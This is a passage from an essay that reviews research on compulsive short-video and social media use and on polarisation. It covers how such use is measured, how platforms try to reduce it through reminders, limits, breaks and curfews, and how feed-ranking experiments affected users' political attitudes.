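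The stock also reflects only very recent viewing. Xu and colleagues set the discount rate at 0.9, which makes weights fall by a factor of ten from one video to the next, so a single video carries about 90% of the total weight. They report that the duration changes little with other rates, though the estimated strength varies and is highest at a rate of about 0.5. Even at that rate, one video carries half the weight. When people talk about addiction, they usually mean a much longer period of use, lasting months or years.

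A positive *w* would not be enough for Becker and Murphy either. It corresponds to α<sub>cs</sub> in their condition, and they say that a positive value is "by no means sufficient" for even a potential addiction. Xu and colleagues' equation omits the rising cost of the stock, which is the part of the theory that could rule out an addiction. It also has no separate term for past use making the user worse off, which is how Becker and Murphy distinguish harmful addictions from beneficial ones.

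Xu and colleagues support their durations by citing other research in which students watched videos for an average of 5.63 minutes at a time, but those videos were lectures, which few people would call addictive. They also report that younger users are more susceptible, with figures of 35.9% for the young, 34.1% for the middle-aged and 30.0% for the old. These figures add up to 100%, so they seem to describe the age make-up of the group with a positive *w*. Without knowing the ages of all the users, we can't tell from them whether young people are at greater risk.

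The model may even be backwards for Nadia. Her trouble begins when she keeps scrolling after the videos have stopped being worth watching, but most of a two-hour session would fall in the recovery phase of Xu and colleagues' curve.

The simulation has the same problems, and it is partly circular because the same equation sets the simulated users' rewards and then measures their addiction. A lower peak could mean that the varied feed had freed people from a compulsion or that it had bored them, and a duller feed might lower the peak further. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that platforms could use the same estimates for growth, by scheduling videos so that adults keep coming back without burning out.

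Still, the contrast with shopping suggests that the method picks up something about how people watch short videos. To find out whether it is compulsion, researchers would need to estimate *w* for people who have also said whether they want to cut back but can't.

### How common the problem is

In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, the Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) had already compared survey answers from 20,505 American users with server logs for the previous four weeks, although they used simpler behavioural measures than *w*. They avoided the word "addiction" and counted use as problematic if a person reported serious harm to their sleep, relationships, work, studies or life in general, and also reported either having little or no control over their time on the site or being very worried about missing posts. They put the share at 3.1%, which they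 consider an upper bound because many other definitions require more symptoms.

Time spent on Facebook is a weak signal of problematic use. People with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on the site than similar users without it, a standardised difference of only 0.28. If both groups' times follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen problematic user would have spent longer on the site than a randomly chosen other user about 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Women in the sample spent 16% more time on Facebook than men, yet men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use.

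Other differences were no larger. People with problematic use had a somewhat greater share of their sessions late at night and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts. But they spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed and sent 62.7% more messages, which Cheng and colleagues say contradicts the image of people trapped in hours of scrolling. This finding may fit Facebook in 2018 better than a short-video app today. The survey also could not reach people who had already left the site.

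Estimates from other surveys vary widely. Cheng and colleagues cite international figures for problematic internet use from 0.3% to 38%, and Eken and colleagues put it at 6–7% of the world's population. Messedi, Kolsi and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of instagram addiction on self esteem in Tunisian doctors*, classed 42.5% of 106 doctors as addicted to Instagram. Their questionnaire has 15 items, each scored from 1 for "never" to 6 for "always". A total above 37 counted as addiction, so an average answer of about 2.5 was enough. Most of the doctors classed as addicted were in the mild range, and only about 6% of the sample scored above it.

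The wording of survey questions can also affect estimates of problematic use. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), a set of notes on the company's own surveys, warns that asking people how often they find it difficult to manage their time on Facebook presumes that they have difficulty, which can inflate the result. The point is sound, although Meta has an obvious interest in low estimates. According to the notes, there is no consensus on how to measure problematic use, and the company had not set out to build a model that predicts it.

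People may also overestimate their own addiction. Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) describes a survey by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood of 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2% had scores that suggested a risk of addiction. The 2% figure is imprecise because it represents roughly eight people. The participants' average age was 44, and teenagers might answer quite differently.

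Someone who doesn't meet clinical criteria can still use an app compulsively. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of their participants and more than an hour for 32%. The participants had volunteered for an experiment on screen time, so they may not be typical. But the estimates suggest that losing an hour a day to poor self-control may be much more common than compulsive use that a clinician would treat.

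This difference helps explain a dispute in 2026 over whether to use the word "addiction". The dispute became more urgent in March, when a court found Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms (Brookings, 2026). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi on both sides. Researchers who accept the term point to loss of control, symptoms like withdrawal, and use that continues despite harm. Sceptics reply that the evidence relies on self-reports, that others have not replicated the findings, and that many heavy users are not seriously impaired unless they already had problems. Nesi would keep the word for the small number of people who cannot stop even though their use significantly impairs them.

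In November other researchers called for health authorities to treat problematic internet use as a global concern, describing it as very common and increasing. The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) reports that their category also includes pornography, online shopping and "cyberchondria", or compulsive searching about one's health. They could be right about that broad category even if Nesi is right that few social media users are addicted.

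### What a flag would tell the platform

If severe cases are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag people who don't have the problem. Suppose 2% of users have it, and a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 users, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 180 | 20 | 200 |
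| Does not | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged users, or about 16%, have the problem, because the detector misclassifies 10% of each group and the unaffected group is 49 times as large. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alarms from 980 to 98 and make about 65% of the flags correct.

These accuracy figures are generous. Eken and colleagues cite studies that predict addiction risk from digital traces, but the signals in Cheng and colleagues' survey were weak. If Facebook had flagged users by time alone, with a cut-off that 10% of unaffected users exceed, only about 16% of problematic users would have been flagged, under the same bell-curve assumption. With 3.1% of users affected, only about one in twenty flagged users would have had a problem. A system that combined many signals should do better, though several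 of those signals partly reflect time spent on the site.

The result also depends on which condition the platform is trying to detect. If 32% of users lost more than an hour a day to poor self-control, and a detector for that problem had 90% sensitivity and specificity, about 81% of the users it flagged would have the problem. A company that announces such a detector should say which condition it detects, because "addiction" and "watches more than they meant to" can differ more than tenfold in prevalence.

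How accurate a flag must be depends on what the platform does with it. In the potato-chip model, the 24 extra videos that Nadia watches on a bad night do her 24 units of harm through lost sleep. Suppose a pause in the feed after midnight would prevent a quarter of that harm, or 6 units. With 2% prevalence, there are 5.4 false alarms for each true case, so the pause does more good than harm overall only if each wrongly flagged user loses less than about 1.1 units a night. If the nurse who has just come off shift gains a net 2 units from each video, a pause that puts her off watching even one would exceed that limit. A small notice that she could dismiss might stay within it.

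Some mistakes also do harm that doesn't show up in viewing time. In a second study, Anderson and Wood told some of 824 daily Instagram users that their use might be addictive before asking how they felt about it. Nautilus reports that these users felt less in control and blamed themselves more than those who answered first, although they also had a stronger desire to cut back. Telling the nurse that she seems addicted could worry her needlessly. It could also backfire with Nadia if it persuades her that she can't stop. Telling Nadia that she was still watching after 1 a.m. on 18 nights this month would give her the facts without a diagnosis.

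The platform could also ask flagged users a follow-up question. If the question were as accurate as the detector, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, asking all 1,160 flagged users would leave 162 true cases and 98 false ones, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be correct. The platform would learn more by asking Nadia whether she has tried to cut back, and what happened when she did, than by asking whether she values the app. People with problematic use in Cheng and colleagues' survey rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than other users did, so asking about value could make her look like a satisfied customer.

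## What happens when platforms try to reduce compulsive use

Platforms already try to help people like Nadia stop scrolling, usually without identifying them. Their measures range in strength from a reminder users can swipe past to a feed that shuts down at midnight.

### Reminders

In March 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. It works more like a reminder, because a teenager can enter a passcode and carry on. GBH's *TikTok sets a new default screen time limit for teen users* (2023) quotes the company as saying the passcode requires teenagers to make "an active decision to extend that time". For children under 13, a parent must enter the passcode, which adds 30 minutes.

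In TikTok's own test, the prompt made little difference. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal documents revealed by faulty redactions in a lawsuit from Kentucky's attorney general. Teenagers used the app for about 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt and 107 with it, a fall of 1.4%. That average could hide a larger effect on some teenagers, such as a 15-minute fall for one in ten and no change for the rest. One executive also described the app's "take a break" videos as a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective". TikTok replied that the lawsuit quotes selectively and takes old documents out of context. In a 2025 guide for parents, TikTok describes a newer measure that interrupts teenagers' feeds at 10 p.m. and offers a guided meditation.

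### The sleep-reminder trial

Some reminders may increase the use they are meant to reduce. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted the campaign as a sign of social responsibility and also used it to study its own ranking.

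From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the score of every sleep-reminder video for the treatment group. The bonus made a reminder more likely to reach the top of the ranking and ended once one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers then sampled 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day, and followed them for about two months.

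Reminders reached 18.48% of users in the treatment group and 2.26% in the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day. The effect on total use then fell to 0.8–1.0% and disappeared after about six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

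Two checks suggest that the bonus caused the difference. It had no effect on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., or on live-stream viewing, which the bonus did not cover.

Most of the treatment group never received a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. The bonus brought reminders to an extra 16.22% of users, and dividing the 14.75% increase by 0.1622 gives about 91%. Luo and colleagues estimate 93%. That figure probably exaggerates how much anyone's habits changed, because it compares the increase with the average late-night use of the whole sample. About a third of the sample never opened the app at those hours, and they lower that average even though the extra reminders could not have reached them.

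### Why the reminder backfired

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender new data on what people would watch. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and had rarely tested that estimate. The bonus made it show these users a celebrity video. It then updated its estimate from their reactions and kept using the new estimate after the bonus ended. The researchers call this "forced exploration". In Nadia's case, the video might show an actor she likes telling her to go to bed. If she watches to the end, the next night's feed could suit her better and keep her up later.

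Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, while books' share was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that had appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign. In almost every category, users also watched a larger proportion of what the system showed them, which suggests it was choosing better videos.

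Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. If the videos had simply persuaded people to stay up, or had been an interesting novelty, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders. If they had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, users should have become keener on celebrity-related categories in particular, but the proportion of videos they watched did not rise in that pattern. The researchers can't rule out that the campaign made people like the whole platform more, although the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

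Habit is harder to rule out, because someone who stays up watching for a week may keep doing so even if the recommender has learned nothing. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed. But people may watch different things at 2 a.m. than at noon, so extra late-night viewing could change the mix of videos by itself. Their evidence from comparing types of user is also weak. The estimated effects are largest, as they expected, among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

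The size of the initial effect is also puzzling. The bonus changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that an average user receives in a day, and the platform updates its models in batches. For the proposed mechanism to explain most of the first week's increase, the system must have quickly learned a lot from very little data.

Nobody in the trial received an ordinary celebrity clip or a plain text reminder, so we can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the celebrity delivering it. The result therefore doesn't show that reminders usually backfire, but it does give platforms a reason to keep them out of the feed, or at least to stop the recommender from training on people's reactions to them.

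### Suggested breaks

A platform may profit from suggesting that people take breaks. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. In their model, use depletes a person's interest much as predators deplete their prey, and a break lets it recover.

Let λ be how often the user asks the system for something, *z* the user's interest on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* the share of requests that the system answers by suggesting a break. The equations are:

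dλ/d*t* = −αλ + β*z*λ(1 − *p*)

d*z*/d*t* = γ*z*(1 − *z*) − δ*z*λ(1 − *p*)

Use declines at rate α unless the recommendations are good enough (β) and the user is interested enough to sustain it. Interest recovers at a rate set by γ, and each video shown reduces it by an amount set by δ. If *p* is the probability that the system suggests a break instead of a video, then at equilibrium interest is *z* = α/[β(1 − *p*)] and the rate of use is λ = (γ/δ)(1 − *z*)/(1 − *p*). Use is highest when *p* = 1 − 2α/β. If that value is negative, the system maximises use by never suggesting a break.

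If α is 1, β is 4 and γ/δ is 1, the best *p* is 0.5. Without breaks, λ settles at 0.75, and with breaks it settles at 1, so the user makes a third more requests. But half of those requests now lead to a break, so the number of videos shown falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Saig and Rosenfeld define engagement by the number of interactions, so by their measure the breaks are a success. Whether they would help Nadia depends on whether her problem is the hours she spends watching or the urge to keep opening the app.

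The model recommends breaks only for people whose β is more than twice their α, the users whose attention the recommendations hold most strongly. That might include many compulsive users, but the model doesn't account for what users planned or regretted. It also assumes that suggesting a break lets interest recover, whereas TikTok's experience suggests that many people scroll past the suggestion.

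Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users based on about a million film ratings. Their schedule of breaks raised long-term engagement by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A simpler rule, which set a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold, did worse and could lower engagement if the threshold was slightly too low. The simulated users followed a version of the method's own equations, so the test shows that the method can find a good schedule if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether people behave that way.

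### Limits that people set for themselves

A commitment device lets people limit their own later choices. Allcott and colleagues tested one in their 2020 "Digital Addiction" experiment. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps combined.

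The researchers randomly gave 60% of the participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. The tool warned users five minutes and one minute before the time ran out, and then closed the app. Some users could get extra time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could get none that day. Anyone could opt out permanently, but only about 4% did.

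Over 12 weeks, people with the tool used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day than people without it, and the effect declined only slightly. Setting limits was optional, but 78% of people with the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

Separately, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Social media use therefore seems to be partly a habit that weakens when people use the apps less for a while.

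Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the 22 minutes saved by the limits because use is habit-forming, and in the model each of those 22 minutes eventually leads to about 1.2 more. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, which the researchers consider conservative.

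Ordinary screen-time tools may work less well. The experiment's surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, whereas most platforms and phones put such tools deep in a settings menu, where few people use them. Allcott and colleagues also point out that most built-in tools, including Apple's and Google's, let users override a limit immediately. They are now studying different waiting times before an override. If temptation passes quickly, a two-minute wait may be enough to make Nadia reconsider, while still letting her back in when she has a good reason. The experiment took place before short videos spread to most large platforms, so the effects might differ now.

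Self-imposed limits largely avoid false alarms, because people decide for themselves whether they need a limit. In the experiment, people who had said at the start that they wanted to cut back benefited more. But limits do little for people who don't recognise that they have a problem, or who have given up trying to cut back.

### More varied feeds

A platform can also change its ranking so that a user sees less of the same thing. TikTok's version, which it calls "dispersion", avoids recommending a series of similar videos on themes that its rules allow but that could be harmful in large amounts, such as sadness or dieting.

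Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the 2025 risk assessment TikTok gave European regulators. TikTok rated the risk from repetitive content, extended use and related problems as "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them, but did not say how much repetition it allows. Part of its evidence for the lower rating was the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion is meant to limit repetition among videos that do not break the rules, so counting removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted its user controls, but not how their feeds changed. The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok's safeguards in November 2026.

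Isola's objection is convincing, and TikTok could answer it with data that would be easy to collect. It could turn dispersion off for a random group of users, then compare how often they and other users received, say, five videos on the same sensitive theme within half an hour. This would show whether dispersion reduces repetition, but not whether it makes users better off. Internal documents described by Allyn and colleagues suggest the problem was real in 2020, when a TikTok employee followed several accounts posting sad content and reported ending up in a "negative" filter bubble after 20 minutes.

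Even if dispersion works, it may not reduce compulsive use. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, more varied feeds lowered a measure of addiction, but that measure could not distinguish compulsion from enjoyment. Variety can also keep people watching. Pinterest raised engagement by rewarding its system for leading people to new interests. If Nadia's feed never becomes repetitive, she has one less reason to put her phone down, so a platform that wants to help her stop might do better to let her get bored.

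### Forced stops

The strongest measures close the app whether or not the user agrees. Britain's government tested some of these on 13- to 17-year-olds for a month, as the newspaper 星島日報 reported in *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026). Some participants could use each platform for only 15 minutes a day, some were blocked from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and some had no social media apps at all. The study found improvements in sleep, concentration, well-being and family life. A month is too short to show whether the gains last, and families who know they are testing a restriction may notice improvements partly because they expect them.

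In July 2026 the government announced a milder version for 16- and 17-year-olds, a six-hour curfew starting at midnight. ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026) describes it as voluntary. *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will be on by default from spring 2027, along with limits on infinite scrolling. Its effect may depend largely on how easy it is to turn off. TikTok's 60-minute limit was also on by default, but it was almost useless because users could get past it by entering a passcode.

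The curfew accompanies a planned ban on social media for under-16s (Reuters, *UK plans default midnight social media curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds*, 2026). More than 300,000 young people will take part in research on how the ban could affect mental health (Manga, *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens*, 2026). Australia already has a similar ban. Allcott and colleagues warn that bans are hard to enforce and may push teenagers towards less regulated services.

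For adults, stopping completely does not seem to help much more than cutting down. Allcott and colleagues report that in one of their earlier experiments, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In a later one, a further five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05. The people they paid to cut down gained 0.09, although they reduced their use by only 39%. These averages include people without a problem, so someone like Nadia may benefit more from stopping. But the results give little support for making every adult stop completely.

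### What should count as success

The Kentucky lawsuit alleges that TikTok judged its 60-minute prompt partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform, and not by whether teenagers spent less time on the app. The company had also planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. If that is accurate, TikTok would have reconsidered a prompt that worked as well as the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which cut use by 16%.

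Time is easy to measure, but less time on an app is not always an improvement. Suppose a platform closes its feed at midnight. The table shows invented results for three cases.

| What happens | Change in minutes on the app | Change in minutes asleep | Is this what she wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia goes to sleep | −70 | +60 | Yes |
| Nadia switches to another app | −70 | 0 | No |
| The nurse gives up and goes to bed | −70 | +40 | No |

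The platform's own records would look the same in all three cases. Measuring sleep would identify the night when Nadia only changed apps, but the nurse's spoiled evening would still count as a success.

Asking people about regret measures compulsive use more directly. In the Digital Addiction experiment, both the limits and the payments made people less likely to report using their phones for longer than intended or losing sleep because of them, and brought their screen time closer to what they considered ideal. Only the payments produced a statistically significant improvement in overall well-being, which came mainly from better concentration. Neither significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A study that asked only about mood could therefore miss that the limits helped people use their phones more as they intended.

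Regret has weaknesses as a measure. People who have just taken part in a programme to reduce their screen time may feel they ought to report progress, or may regret less because they have stopped expecting to control themselves. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by recording people's plans beforehand and comparing them with what people do. They can also measure sleep directly, as Avery, Giuntella and Jiao did with activity trackers in *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, a field experiment with students. Paying the students to sleep more made them sleep longer, and some evidence suggested that the effect outlasted the payments.

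The main test of an attempt to reduce compulsive use should be whether people get closer to using the platform as they planned. Sleep is a useful second measure for those who, like Nadia, want to stop because they are tired. A platform could ask volunteers what time they want to stop each night, randomly give half of them a tool that closes the feed at that time, and compare when the two groups put down their phones and fell asleep. It would need to follow both groups for at least two months, because the sleep reminders were still affecting late-night use eight weeks after the campaign ended.

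## Polarisation: what it is, what feeds do to it and what reduces it

A platform can compare what Nadia did last night with what she had planned. Tom's viewing doesn't break any plan of his, so to tell whether he is becoming polarised, a platform has to look for a change in his politics. "Polarised" can refer to at least four different changes, and a person can undergo one without the others.

### Four kinds of change

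Tom's positions might become more extreme. Researchers measure this by asking people about policies and placing their answers on a scale. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) averaged people's answers to eight questions on the minimum wage into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). An increase of 0.2 makes someone who starts at 0.7 more extreme but brings someone who starts at 0.3 to the middle.

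He might also come to dislike his opponents more. Researchers usually measure this, which they call affective polarisation, by asking people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the gap between the two ratings. If Tom gave his own side 75 and the other side 35 in January, and gives them 80 and 15 in June, his gap has grown from 40 to 65. This can happen without any change in the policies he supports. Some surveys also ask how comfortable people would be having friends on the other side.

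A narrower diet means more of what Tom sees comes from sources on his own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured this with a Facebook classifier that scores each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score is the average for the people who follow it or share its posts. Pages at 0.4 or below count as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. Because the measure is based on a source's audience and not the content of its posts, a cake recipe from a page with conservative followers counts as conservative content.

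Finally, Tom might come to hold more false beliefs. Researchers measure this by asking people whether particular claims are true, for example claims about misconduct in an election. This requires somebody to decide first which claims are false.

Only the diet is directly visible in a platform's logs, and it is a poor guide to the rest. Tom might watch hostile videos to argue with them, and he might read newspapers that the platform has no record of. If his views did change, they may have changed before his viewing did, perhaps after an argument at work. Experiments also show that researchers can greatly change what people see without measurably changing what they think.

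### When growing conviction is reasonable

Even if Tom were more certain than he was in January, that would not show that anything had gone wrong, because people should become more confident as supporting evidence accumulates. Suppose he first thinks it 60% likely that a housing policy has raised rents, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He then reads three independent reports, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. His odds should rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or about 92%.

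The same evidence can also move reasonable people's beliefs further apart, as Jern, Chang and Kemp argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). Suppose Tom and a neighbour both think it 50% likely that a policing policy works, and the ministry then announces that it does. Tom believes the ministry would announce this 90% of the time if the policy worked and 30% of the time if it didn't, so he should now be 75% confident. His neighbour believes the ministry announces success mainly to hide failures, and puts the figures at 30% and 60%, so the neighbour's confidence should fall to 33%. Neither has reasoned badly, though at least one of them is wrong about the ministry.

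The rent example assumes that Tom saw the reports because of what happened to rents. But a feed that has learned what he watches might have shown him three such reports whether or not the policy had raised rents. In that case, the reports should barely change how confident he is, even if they are all accurate. If he doesn't allow for this, he will be more confident than he should be. The fault would be in how the feed selected his evidence, and a platform could investigate that without deciding whether Tom is right about rents.

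Dislike needs a justification of its own. A policy can be badly mistaken without its millions of supporters being contemptible.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Engagement-based ranking selects more hostile political posts. In the audit of 806 Twitter users, Milli and colleagues found that posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more hostility towards the other side than the newest posts from accounts people followed, by 0.24 standard deviations. The political posts it chose were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, a large difference. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. But participants reported their feelings after each post, so the survey measured an immediate reaction, not a lasting change.

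The largest tests of lasting change took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academics to alter the feeds of consenting users. In one experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some users got a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. Their positions on issues, dislike of opponents and political knowledge did not change significantly.

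Another of the experiments removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to the science news site Scimex, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants ended up knowing less about the news and were no less polarised.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the popular idea that echo chambers polarise people. They found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side, and only about one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. For a randomly chosen half of 23,377 users, they then ranked everything posted by friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics lower in their feeds. Over three months, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, against 53.7% for the other half.

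The experiment had no detectable effect on any of its eight main measures of attitudes, which included dislike of opponents, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. It was large enough for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. They also found no significant effect in any of the 272 subgroup results they had planned to examine. Users partly resisted the change, in that they saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to react to the ones they did see.

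Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people. For three of the experiments, they built a copy of YouTube with real videos and recommendations. Participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some people got three recommendations out of four that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

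The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones, and liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. Attitudes barely moved, except in one study of the minimum wage, where some groups ended up more conservative by 0.03 or 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment used sequences of recommendations arranged to become steadily more extreme, because some critics had claimed that YouTube's do this and the real ones that the researchers collected did not. The arranged sequences had no substantial effect on opinions either.

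The surveys were probably sensitive enough to detect a change, since moderates' opinions did respond to which side's video they saw first. But we can't infer from half an hour of viewing what six months would do to Tom, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

The randomised experiment on X mentioned earlier, which ran for seven weeks in 2023, found the clearest effect of a commercial feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Overall, their opinions on policy and current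 events moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Their party identification and their dislike of the other party did not change.

People who moved in the other direction, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, showed no significant change in any political attitude.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. X's algorithm changed opinions on policy but not affective polarisation, so a study that measured only affective polarisation would have reported no effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are harder to change than opinions about the week's news.

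An experiment's results may also depend on whether it switches an algorithm on or off. Users who moved to X's algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and they would go on seeing those accounts in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of similar users who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain the null results at Meta, where participants had already used the algorithm before researchers turned it off. If they are right, a chronological feed is a poor inaction baseline for a long-standing user like Tom, because turning off his recommender today would not undo its past effect on which accounts he follows.

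This explanation is plausible but not certain. The effect of switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The platforms differ too. X promoted conservative posts to users of all parties, and an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might have had no net effect on opinion.

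Changes to ranking could have larger effects over longer periods than the experiments covered. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* points out that in the Meta experiments, the estimated effect of a month and a half of changed ranking on affective polarisation was less than 0.03 standard deviations, while in the United States it has grown by 1.1 standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 that recurred in full every month and a half would add up to 1.2 in five years. Effects probably don't accumulate so neatly, and the Institute gives other reasons to doubt that social media has contributed much, but the experiments were too small and short to settle the question.

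I suspect that the most important difference is how much hostile material each experiment removed.

Like-minded posts are not necessarily hostile. When Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by a third, the uncivil share of the feed fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Treated users saw about 50 fewer like-minded posts a day, and only three or four of those would have been political if the share was about 7%, as on Facebook as a whole. Experiments that target hostile posts directly have had more success.

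### Showing people the other side

Showing Tom what his opponents think would broaden his feed, but it could also polarise him further. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from politicians and opinion leaders on the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant. The simulated recommender that learned to provoke its users was based on this finding.

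Opposing views do not always backfire. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Levy in which people subscribed to news organisations from the other side, and the gap in their feelings towards the parties narrowed by about one degree. A news report may be easier to accept than a message from an opposing politician. A well-meant burst of opposing posts could still make Tom more hostile, and the platform would not learn this from his clicks.

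### Reducing hostility

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, moved hostile posts within people's feeds rather than changing the balance between the parties. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising, and they made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment began.

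After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. A week later, the users who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than a separate control group. The two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, which makes it more likely that the posts caused them. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the true effect of showing fewer of the posts could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

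Users also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but the difference did not appear in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The treatment cut exposure to polarising posts by 91%, which may be why it succeeded where the Facebook experiment did not. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the treatment ended, so we don't know how long the extra warmth lasted.

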